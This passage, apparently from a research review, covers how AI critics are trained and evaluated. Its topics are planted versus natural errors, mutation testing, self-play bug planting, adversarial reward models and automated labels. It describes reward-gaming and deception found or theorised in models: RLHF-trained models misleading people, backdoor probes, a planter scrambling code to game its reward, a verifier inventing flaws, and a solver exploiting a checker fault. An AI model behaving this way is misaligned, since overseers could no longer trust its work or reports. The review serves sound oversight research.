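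In the other seven programs, people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them realistic. Across these programs, the tests caught 90 to 99% of the mutants but only 63 to 93% of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-planted faults are probably harder to detect than real ones, so experiments that use them underestimate how well tests work. The evidence for this is indirect, because no program had both real and hand-planted faults. The people who assembled the hand-planted set had also discarded 38% of the original faults for being too easy to detect and 18% for being too hard.

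A test with planted errors can therefore understate recall as well as overstate it. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were also harder than the natural ones that people had already caught. McAleese and colleagues had asked their contractors for subtle bugs, and the people who assembled the faults for the C programs had discarded more easy ones than hard ones. Mahmud's planted bugs, which were mechanical single changes, were easier than the natural ones. Interpreting a score on planted errors requires knowing how they were chosen.

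### Mutants written by language models

Standard mutation tools can't imitate every real fault. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) gives the example of a program that calls the wrong function. Most tools have no rule for changing function calls, because trying all the possible replacements would produce far too many mutants. In one real case, a time zone library gave wrong results for negative values until its developer added a call to a function that removes the minus sign. Planting that bug would require deleting the call.

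Tip and colleagues' tool, *LLMorpheus*, blanks out a piece of a program and asks a language model for buggy replacements. They tried it on the corrected versions of four programs that had contained real bugs. In every case, it produced either the original bug or a mutant that failed the same tests. However, they had directed the tool to the part of the program where the bug had been, which nobody could do for a bug that hasn't been found.

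A later and larger study, *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely such mutants resemble 851 real Java bugs. It checked whether the tests that exposed each bug also detected mutants of the same program. The tests did this for 76% of the bugs when language models wrote the mutants, compared with 44% when tools followed fixed rules. The models also made more varied changes, though more of their mutants failed to compile. Even with the best method by this measure, only 52% of the mutants were coupled to real bugs.

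Showing the model real bugs helps further. For *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team collected 130,000 bugs that programmers had fixed. For each piece of code, their system gives the language model similar bugs from the collection as examples. They also trained models on mutants coupled to real bugs. For 93% of 1,991 other bugs, the bug's tests also killed mutants from the new system, compared with 58% for the earlier method.

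They measured the similarity between a mutant and a bug with the Ochiai coefficient:

tests that both fail ÷ √(tests the mutant fails × tests the bug fails).

If a mutant fails four tests and a bug fails nine, with three in common, the coefficient is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5. It would be 1 if they failed the same tests. The average was 0.38 with the new method and 0.26 with the earlier one, so even mutants modelled on real bugs usually behave rather differently from those bugs. The examples also came from bugs that programmers had already found, so they may not represent the bugs that programmers miss.

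### Why a correlation does not give a critic's recall

The main result from mutation testing, as Tip and colleagues put it, is that if one set of tests detects more mutants than another, it will probably detect more real faults too. This helps a developer choose between the two sets, but it doesn't show what share of real faults either one detects. The result therefore doesn't justify using planted errors to measure what share of real errors a critic finds.

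Suppose three critics catch 70, 80 and 90% of planted errors, and 30, 40 and 50% of natural ones, respectively. The two scores correlate perfectly, so a developer who picks the critic with the best planted score will also get the one that catches the most natural errors. But that critic misses half of the natural errors, while a developer relying on its planted score would expect it to miss only a tenth.

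When scores are near the maximum, even the ranking becomes unreliable. In Mahmud's comparison, o4-mini caught all 42 planted bugs and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one, but o4-mini missed three natural bugs and Gemini missed none. Differences of one to three bugs could easily be due to chance. The planted test also can't rank the half of the reviewers that got perfect scores against each other. It did at least identify the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which also did worst on the natural bugs.

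Tests and critics also detect errors differently. A test runs the program and compares its output with the correct output, so it cannot distinguish two bugs that produce the same wrong output. A critic that only reads the code may notice one of them because a symbol is obviously wrong, but accept the other as correct. Coupling shows that the same tests expose a mutant and a real fault, but not that a reader would find them equally easy to see. This may be why mutants gave nearly the right answer for the space agency's program but not for Mahmud's reviewers.

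Developers could correct for the difference by measuring it on a sample of natural errors. In Mahmud's data, the models missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones, so a developer could multiply the number of misses predicted from planted bugs by three. But this factor is very uncertain. The 95% ranges for the miss rates are 3.7 to 7.9% for natural bugs and 0.8 to 3.4% for planted ones, and combining their extremes gives a factor from about 1 to 10. Those ranges are also too narrow, because they treat the 504 pairs as independent. The factor could change with the reviewer, the kind of work or the model that wrote it. For example, when Jingxuan He and colleagues trained detectors on planted bugs, the detectors' recall fell by more than half on real ones.

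Measuring the factor also requires natural errors found by some means other than the critic. A simulator can find such errors in small circuits. For work that cannot be tested automatically, developers would again depend on errors that people had noticed.

### Planted deception and unintended deception

Researchers can also plant bad behaviour in a model rather than an error in a piece of work. They might deliberately train a model to mislead people, which gives them known cases of deception for testing a detector. But the detector can still fail on models that mislead people without anyone having intended it.

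A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The researchers tried to detect this behaviour with probing, which trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used probes to detect models with deliberately planted deceptive behaviour, such as a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. The method did not generalise to the models in Wen's study, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

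Unlike a critic, a probe reads the model's internal activity rather than its answers, but the result is still a reason not to judge detectors only on planted cases. One possible explanation is that a model trained to deceive has an internal signal for when it is deceiving, while a model that only learned to write convincing answers may have no signal that they are wrong. A detector that relied on such a signal would work only on the first model.

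## Systems that learn to plant harder errors

A constructor that follows fixed rules keeps planting the same kinds of error even after a critic has learned to catch them. CriticGPT's contractors looked for bugs that the current critic missed, but people work slowly and can plant only what occurs to them. Some researchers have therefore trained a model to plant errors and rewarded it for ones that are hard to catch or repair. Such a model might keep finding weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but it might also settle on one kind of error and make it ever harder to spot, which would do little to help a critic find other kinds.

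### One model that plants bugs and repairs them

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single language model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. They started from an early version of Code World Model, Meta's coding model with 32 billion parameters. For each software project, the model received only the source code and the other software needed to run it, and had to work out for itself how to run the project's tests. Training repeated the following cycle:

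1. The model edits the code so that some tests fail.
2. It deletes or weakens some of those tests, because real bugs also slip past the tests that a project already has.
3. A program checks that the bug is real. The tests must pass on the original code, a minimum number must fail after the edit, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The program also restores each edited file on its own, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes no failing test.
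4. The same model, with a different prompt, tries to repair the project, usually eight times. It sees the changes to the tests in reverse, which tell it how the code should behave.
5. The program puts the original tests back and runs them on each attempt. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes.
6. Code from a failed attempt becomes a new bug for the model to repair.

The bugs from failed repairs contain the model's own natural errors as well as planted ones. This could help because some models that learned from planted errors failed to recognise natural ones. Wei and colleagues did not turn failed repairs of these new bugs into further bugs because they expected increasing overlap with existing bugs. None of their experiments leaves out the bugs from failed repairs, so it is unknown how much these bugs contribute.

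### The reward for planting

The planting reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. It is

1 − (1 + *α*)*s* if *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, and −*α* if *s* is 0 or 1,

where *α* is 0.8. A bug that fails the checks earns −1. With eight attempts, the rewards include the following.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | *s* | Reward for planting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
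| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The best result is a bug that the model repairs only once, but the model can't reliably aim for that. If it can repair a certain bug 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the planting reward will be −0.8. For a bug that the model repairs with probability *p*, the average reward works out as

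1 − (1 + *α*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)⁸].

This is highest when *p* is about 0.25, close to the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give. For the bug with a 5% chance of repair, it is about −0.28.

The reward therefore ties the difficulty of planted bugs to what the model can already repair. It penalizes the model for planting a bug that it never repairs, even if the tests confirm that the bug is real. As the model learns to repair some of these bugs, they become worth planting, so the difficulty can rise. But the reward gives the model no reason to plant flaws far beyond its current ability, which matter most for supervising very capable systems.

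This part of the reward made little difference. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler version that gave 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other, and the model did almost as well. They suspect that the model can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. Continuing to plant new bugs did matter, because the model did worse when it only practised repairing bugs saved from earlier runs. Training only on planting made it worse at repair.

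### Gains in repairing natural bugs

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder ones. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than one that practised on the same projects using problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. These results are good evidence that the model's skills transfer, because the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English and the self-play model had practised only on bugs specified by tests.

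The size of the gain is less certain. Wei and colleagues made one attempt at each problem in SWE-bench Verified and put the standard error of a comparison at about 2 points. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in leading models' training data. These faults affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models with the same starting point, but they could still distort a difference of a few points.

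Other researchers have obtained smaller gains from self-play SWE-RL. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using the same nine-billion-parameter starting model and the same number of training examples. Self-play SWE-RL raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 47.0%, and the paper's own method raised it to 50.4%. This second method summarises the model's past failures and successes and uses the summaries to decide which bugs to plant. It also favours bugs that change the model in the same direction as training on a trusted set of held-out tasks would.

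In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of Self-play SWE-RL and applied it to a different model, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%. That gain is about the size of the variation between repeated evaluations. A separate diagnostic test suggests one reason why self-play can stall. Of 63 groups of four attempts to repair planted bugs, 47 contained only failures and 3 contained only successes, so only 13 had the mix of both that the training method learns from.

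A stronger model repaired 17 of these 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, so many of them were possible to fix. Both papers present rival methods, so their versions of Self-play SWE-RL may not be the best possible, but their results suggest that the original gains depend on the starting model and the scale of training.

Self-play SWE-RL trains a model to repair known bugs, whereas a critic must notice bugs without being told they exist. Each planted bug comes with hidden tests that could help label examples for a critic, but Wei and colleagues did not try this.

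### Harder bugs of the same kind

When Wei and colleagues just asked the model to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line edits, such as changing "var = 0" to "var = 1". These bugs passed the checks, but the model learned little from them. The researchers got better results by telling the model to remove large pieces of code, and the best results by alternating that instruction with one to undo old changes recorded in the project's history.

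Much of the variety in the bugs therefore came from people. The researchers chose the two instructions, and the projects' programmers had made the old changes. Undoing a change that fixed a bug brings back a natural bug, but one that somebody had already found.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that more capable models would not necessarily plant more varied bugs. A planter earns its best reward whenever the solver succeeds at the right rate, and it can reach that rate by adjusting a single feature of the task, a strategy they call "tunnel-vision". If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the planter can add digits as the solver improves and never set any other kind of problem. In software, it could hide one type of bug in increasingly confusing code.

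The planter could also stop the solver from learning anything by adding code that fails at random with a chosen probability, then scrambling the whole project so that the solver can't find the addition. The planter would then earn its highest reward indefinitely. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities and don't report that their model used them. They conclude that this kind of self-play, unlike self-play in chess or Go, should not run to its limit. They recommend basing the bugs on a large variety of real code and keeping the planter close to its original instructions.

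### Learning to deceive a process reward model

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies a similar idea to verifiers. Its system, Adversarially Trained PRMs (APRM), has two models with eight billion parameters each. The generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematics solution, and the process reward model judges whether the new step is correct.

The generator earns 1 if its step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong but rejected, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of its training examples are original steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model keeps its ability to catch older errors.

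A program, rather than a language model or a person, determines whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original step, which comes from a worked solution in the training data. The program first checks that the two steps are similar in length, wording and meaning. It then uses algebra software and numerical tests to check whether they are equivalent, and looks for specific faults such as division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem used where its conditions don't hold.

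This method needs a correct solution to every training problem, and it can mistake a correct step for an error because it differs from the original. If the original step is "2*x* = 6" and the generator writes "*x* = 3", the new step is correct, but the algebra check would find that the two expressions differ. The paper doesn't report how often the program's verdicts agree with a mathematician's.

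The researchers tested APRM by having it check the steps of four other models as they solved problems. They report that the solvers' accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the strongest earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data. The paper's individual scores imply smaller average gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. One printed average is also wrong in APRM's favour. The paper lists 72.6% for the earlier reward model with one solver, but the five scores behind that figure average 79.9%.

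By the same individual scores, APRM did slightly worse than the earlier model on problems like those in its training data. All of its advantage came from less familiar problems, which is encouraging for transfer. It also agreed with human labels more than the other methods did on a sample of solution steps from PRM800K. The paper does not test a frozen generator with everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training the generator.

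The paper tracks the generator's errors on one problem about a die whose numbers change after the first roll. Early in training, the error was a miscount of the odd faces. Later it was a misreading of the rule for changing the numbers, and later still a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights. These are different kinds of mistake, so in this case the generator did more than refine a single error. But the researchers chose the example, and all three mistakes would be familiar to a mathematics teacher.

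APRM often missed errors in which a theorem is used where its conditions don't hold. In one case, it accepted an argument that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate. The researchers suspect that the generator is poor at producing such errors, perhaps because it is a small model. If so, the generator's abilities limit this critic much as the imagination of the people who plant errors limits other critics.

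The paper also offers a mathematical argument that the generator won't settle on a few errors. Training penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, and at the best solution the probability of each possible step is proportional to

original probability × exp(expected reward ÷ *τ*),

where *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. No step's probability can fall to zero if it started above zero. But *τ* is only 0.01 in the experiments, so if one step has an expected reward one point higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. (A bonus for variety, which this formula leaves out, would halve the exponent.) An error can therefore remain possible in theory but be so rare that the reward model never sees it.

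### Harder cases of five known kinds

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic against a "sneaky generator" that chooses from five predefined types of error. Both started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and first learned from steps that people had labelled.

The system confirms an error by repeated sampling, without needing a worked solution. It counts the altered step as wrong if another model reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step but never from the altered one. This rule discards errors that the other model can recover from.

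Because the list of error types is fixed, the generator can only produce harder or more varied cases of those five. Its errors did get harder to catch, fooling the original critic 20.6% of the time in the first version and 30.3% in the third.

The critic also improved on natural errors. On ProcessBench, where people had labelled the steps of models' solutions, its average accuracy on right and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. So harder errors of familiar kinds can be useful even if the generator never invents a new kind.

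On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, the critic's average accuracy also rose, from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. The critic objected less often, which reduced false alarms but is a drawback in a critic meant to find errors that people miss.

Difficulty mattered more here than in Self-play SWE-RL. When Chen and colleagues added examples from a game in which the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect the one-sided game made the critic overfit. They then matched the generator with an older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and training on those examples produced the final accuracy of 77.7%.

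### Flaws that a test can confirm

A critic can also learn from an adversary that tries to avoid mistakes instead of planting them. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write biographies or programs, while a critic named a likely flaw, such as a false statement or an input the program would mishandle. An outside validator then checked the complaint. For biographies, it compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward if the complaint was right, and the writer earned one if it was wrong.

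The errors in this method are natural, and they change as the program writer improves. When the researchers stopped training the critic, the writer learned to avoid the problems the critic looked for, and the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. For a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. This supports the idea that critics need to adapt, although the experiment measured precision, not recall.

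The method depends on the validator. When Mian Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the factual accuracy of the biographies fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% the model had achieved before training.

In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped penalising the generator for harmless changes, and only 12.1% of its changes then passed the test for a real error. Without that test, the other 87.9% would also have entered the critic's training data as errors. The test was strict and may have rejected some real errors, but a critic trained on all the changes would learn to object to a great deal of sound work.

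These systems can therefore work without human judges when something else reliably confirms the flaw, such as tests for code, known answers for mathematics problems or a reference source for factual claims.

There may be no such check for an argument about how to design a safe AI system, or for a forecast that can't be tested for decades. A generator rewarded for deceiving the critic could then make a harmless change, claim that it was an error, and earn the reward whenever the critic accepted the work. Having another model judge the dispute would help only if that model could tell whether the change was an error, and the generator might learn to deceive it too. These experiments all use questions that an expert could settle, and none compares the trained critic with human reviewers.

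### How to tell new kinds of error from harder ones

A planter may learn to fool the critic or defeat the solver more often without finding a new kind of error. To check, researchers could mix errors from the beginning, middle and end of training and have experts sort them by kind without knowing when each was made. The planter would be widening its range if the later errors belonged to more kinds, but only making errors harder if the kinds stayed the same and the errors took longer to find. The experts would need to agree on the categories beforehand, since almost any two bugs look different if the categories are narrow enough.

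A more informative test would leave out one kind of error, as in the test proposed earlier for human constructors. For example, researchers could remove misused theorems from the planter's initial examples and instructions, and see whether it began to produce them. They would then train one critic on this planter's errors and another on the same number of errors from a planter that had stopped learning, and compare their recall on natural errors of that kind. If the first critic's recall improved more, that would show that a learning planter can go beyond the errors its designers gave it. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

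## Automated labels for errors nobody planted

Instead of planting errors, developers can collect the mistakes that models make anyway and label them automatically. This avoids the risk that planted errors don't resemble real ones. But nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, so the labels have to come from another source, such as the known answer to a problem, a correct solution, or another model's judgement. Any of these sources can produce wrong labels, and the critic trains on those along with the right ones.

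### When the solver recovers from a mistake

Repeated sampling, the method behind Math-Shepherd, scores a step by how often a solver continuing from it reaches the known final answer. The score therefore depends on the solver as well as the step.

Suppose the problem is to find the area left after cutting a 3 × 3 square from a 12 × 8 sheet. The answer is 96 − 9 = 87, but a model writes:

1. The sheet has an area of 12 × 8 = 96.
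2. The square has an area of 3 × 3 = 6.
3. The remaining area is 96 − 6 = 90.

Step 2 is wrong, but when the solver continues from it, five of eight completions correct the slip and reach 87, so step 2 scores 5/8. After step 3, all eight completions end with 90, so step 3 scores 0. If one success is enough for a step to count as correct, step 2 passes and step 3 is labeled the first error. A critic trained on this example learns to accept 3 × 3 = 6 and to reject a subtraction that follows correctly from it.

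The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a solver succeeds only 10% of the time after a good step, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight completions will fail and the step will count as wrong. More completions would not fix this. If the solver recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, then after thousands of completions that step's score would settle at 0.2, higher than the good step's 0.1.

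In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to label the solutions in ProcessBench, and compared the results with the human labels. Some labels put the first error too early, mostly on problems that the labelling model seldom solved. Others put it too late, and these also appeared on problems that the model usually solved, particularly with a Qwen model that was good at recovering from mistakes. The late labels were usually close to the true error.

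Their method uses these patterns to reduce the damage. It keeps only problems that the labelling model solves fairly reliably, and it replaces the pass-or-fail labels of the two steps before the apparent error with partial scores. Each score is the solver's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the solver gets a problem right 80% of the time but only 40% from a certain step, the label is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. In the area problem, a solver that always succeeded from the start would give step 2 a label of 5/8 instead of 1. That is still too high for a wrong step, but the critic no longer learns that the step is certainly fine.

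### A comparison with human step labels

Ding and colleagues applied this method to 7,500 mathematics questions with known answers. Three small models produced 197,000 labelled examples, which the researchers used to train a seven-billion-parameter process reward model. They compared it with a model of the same size and family trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

In ProcessBench, a critic must identify the first wrong step or accept the solution as correct. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. The model trained on automated labels averaged 59.1 and the one trained on human labels 56.5. These averages support the claim that *SCAN* surpasses human-labelled data, but the two separate accuracies make it look much weaker.

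| Problem set, from easiest to hardest | First errors found: automated labels | First errors found: human labels | Correct solutions accepted: automated labels | Correct solutions accepted: human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% | 53% | 91% | 95% |
| MATH | 59% | 48% | 74% | 90% |
| OlympiadBench | 44% | 36% | 48% | 87% |
| Omni-MATH | 38% | 30% | 53% | 86% |

The model trained on automated labels found more errors on every set, but it also wrongly faulted about half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems, compared with about one in seven for the model trained on human labels. Its F1 score was nearly 5 points lower on OlympiadBench and almost identical on Omni-MATH, so its higher average came entirely from the two easier sets. One possible reason is that *SCAN* discards problems the labelling model rarely solves, which would leave the critic with few examples of correct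 reasoning on hard problems.

*Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, so a critic that matches one trained on PRM800K may not match one trained on careful expert labels.

The corrections to repeated sampling seem to matter. A model from the same family trained on 445,000 ordinary Math-Shepherd examples had an average F1 score of 28.9. It accepted 94% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench but found only 7% of the first errors. Labels that mark a mistake as correct whenever the solver can recover from it would produce this leniency, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. Another model of the same size scored 73.5 after training on 1.5 million examples whose labels used both repeated sampling and a much larger model's judgement. Outside information of this kind therefore seems to help more than correcting the sampling, though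 this model also had far more data.

### Writing critiques with a correct solution at hand

A final answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing where. A complete correct solution gives a labeller more to work with. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used such solutions to train a critic without a stronger model to teach it. Their method, SCRIT, starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters. When they asked this model to criticise wrong solutions directly, it often approved them. SCRIT works as follows:

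1. Seven models attempt 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and the researchers sort the attempts into right and wrong by their final answers.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model reads one of the right solutions and notes the main ideas and likely mistakes.
3. It then criticises a different solution to the same problem, step by step. If it finds an error, it stops there and writes a corrected ending.
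4. The same model checks the corrected solution, and the researchers discard the critique if this check finds any errors.
5. The researchers train the model on the remaining critiques without showing it the reference solutions, so that it learns to manage without them.

SCRIT does not use a stronger critic, but it relies on known answers and reference solutions, which supply information the critic lacks when it works alone. The reference solutions came from seven models, some specialised in mathematics, so they could show the critic how to solve problems it would have got wrong.

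Training raised the critic's average F1 score on human-labelled errors from 37.8% to 45.0%. On a separate test with deliberately incorrect solutions, the share it corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On solutions the original model had written itself, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. This gain may be small because many of those solutions didn't need correcting, or because the model has trouble finding its own mistakes.

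Tang and colleagues also compared SCRIT with planted errors. Using the same problems and solutions, they had the model plant a bug in a correct solution and then write a critique and a correction. After training on 170,000 examples, the critic that learned from planted bugs averaged 49.0% on the correction tests, while the SCRIT critic averaged 58.3%. Before training, the model averaged 53.0%, so training on planted bugs made it worse. The planted bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. This result is evidence against asking a model to plant bugs without further guidance, but not necessarily against adversarial planting, which is meant to prevent such repetition.

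SCRIT's labels can be wrong because a reference solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, or because the model misplaces an error even with a good reference. The model sometimes approved every step but the last, which it rejected because the answer didn't match. The check on corrections removes some of these faulty critiques, and without it the F1 score in a smaller experiment fell from 40.2% to 37.2%. But about 92% of critiques passed the check for GSM8K, a set of school problems, compared with 27% for olympiad problems, so the method produces the least data for the kind of work that people find hardest to check.

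It also needs problems with checkable answers. Without them, the researchers couldn't sort solutions into right and wrong, and a flawed reference could lead the model to "correct" good work. Tang and colleagues trained another version on 10,000 examples from science problems, which also had known answers, and that version improved on science tests too. An essay on AI policy has no such answer, and two good essays might reach opposite conclusions.

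### Judging proofs by checking many times

A proof has no final number to compare with a stored one. To label proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2* relied first on experts and then on models doing a great deal of checking. Its verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any flaws, and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or omits details;
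- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The developers collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs. They then trained the verifier with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's.

A verifier can get this reward without finding the real flaw. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it leaves out a case. A verifier that misses the omission, reports a nonexistent error in a different line and gives 0 still gets the full reward. The developers therefore asked experts to mark the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the two rewards, so a verifier that gives the right score gets 0.5 if its report is rated 0.5, and nothing if its report is rated 0.

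The reports' average quality mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those marks, and the verifier had been trained to earn high marks from it. Marks from experts would have been better evidence that the verifier had stopped inventing flaws.

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to label them. The developers automated the labelling, reasoning that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The verifier analyses each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verification step checks that report several times and confirms it by majority vote. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label. If the checks confirm no flaws, the label is 1. The developers discard the remaining cases or send them to experts.

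In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The developers write that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgement, but they give no agreement rate. The process still relied indirectly on expert knowledge, because both kinds of checking had been learned from expert marks in earlier rounds.

Experts later graded the proofs that the finished system rated most highly. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results are good indirect evidence for the verifier, since training a proof writer against a badly mistaken verifier would probably have produced convincing but false proofs. Experts can judge proofs of these problems themselves, so the automation mainly saved them time.

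More checking helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If one analysis finds a flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶⁴). If the verifier never notices the flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one. The proof then receives a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of rigorous work. Mahmud's experiment on circuit designs suggests that this could happen often, because five runs of the same model usually gave the same verdict.

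### Why some wrong labels average out

The damage done by wrong labels depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a labeller faults 80% of flawed steps and, by mistake, 10% of good ones, and that its mistakes are random within each group. Any particular label may be wrong, but over many examples flawed steps attract far more objections than good ones. The difference is

1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7,

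where 0.2 is the share of flawed steps that the labeller passes and 0.1 the share of good steps that it faults. A critic can learn from this difference as long as it stays above zero. *Checking the Checkers* uses the same quantity to describe how random errors weaken the training signal for models that solve problems.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 flawed steps, 50 of each of 20 kinds, and the labeller wrongly marks 50 of them as correct. If those mistakes are random, only about two or three fall on each kind, and the critic can still learn to flag all 20 kinds. But if all 50 fall on one kind, the critic learns to accept that kind every time.

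As with the unnoticed race conditions described earlier, a test using the same labeller would rank the worse critic higher. That critic would score 100%, while the one that correctly objects to all 20 kinds would score 95%. More data from the same labeller would not reveal the problem.

*Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments that show a similar contrast, though they trained solvers instead of critics. In one, a model started at 4.8% on a mathematics test and reached 75.9% with correct rewards. When the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.0%. In another experiment, the checker rewarded wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. The solver had found an exploitable pattern, much as a proof verifier could earn full marks by inventing flaws.

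Errors that a model can't exploit can still do harm if they match mistakes the model already makes. In another experiment, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. A statistical correction that works for random errors failed here, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. A critic that labels its own training data could have a similar problem.

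Random errors can be harmful. One Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions. A critic can also memorise individual labels instead of learning the general pattern, and Ding and colleagues found that their process reward model quickly overfitted wrong labels without their corrections. For automated labelling, though, systematic errors are probably the greater danger. Repeated sampling fails most often on particular kinds of problem, such as those that are too hard for the solver, and a model judge tends to miss the same kinds of flaw each time.

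### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models as judges and taking a majority vote helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If nine independent judges were each wrong on 20% of items, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But models learn from similar data by similar methods, so their mistakes overlap, and most of the benefit of voting is lost. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

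Better ways of combining the judges' votes might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the results conflict. In that study, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached. In another study, a method that allowed for shared causes of error beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues call the risk an "echo chamber" in their survey of process reward models. If the labeller resembles the model whose work it labels, both may accept the same plausible mistake, and training will then reinforce it. They recommend a council of models, with different designs and training data, to check each other's judgements for weaknesses. The evidence on the nine judges suggests that a council of different leading models may not be diverse enough.

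Models don't always miss the same errors, however. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, all the systems together caught far more of the planted errors than the best one did alone. Pooling every system's reports works better here than a majority vote, which would discard an error that only one system noticed. But pooling also produces more false alarms, unless something else can check each report.

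Voting among samples from one model is riskier still. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the most common answer was wrong for 26% of the questions in one mathematics set and 73% of those in a harder competition set. In one training run that used the most common answer as the label, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising as if training were going well.

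A little outside checking can prevent this. In one study reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, true labels for 20% of the problems stopped a similar collapse when the researchers chose those problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random. Human labels may therefore be most useful where automated labels are likely to be wrong in a consistent way.

### What human critiques add, and where they stop

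People can also supply reasons that a simple verdict doesn't include. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with models that compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. A model that chooses at random is right half the time, so rewarding only the choice can reinforce a bad critique that happens to precede a correct choice.

The researchers used 60,000 pairs of responses with known preferences, 12,000 of which also had human critiques. From these critiques they trained a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A critique's quality is

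2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. The critic earns this bonus only if it also chooses the right response. The helpers can then judge critiques of the other 48,000 pairs, which have no human critique.

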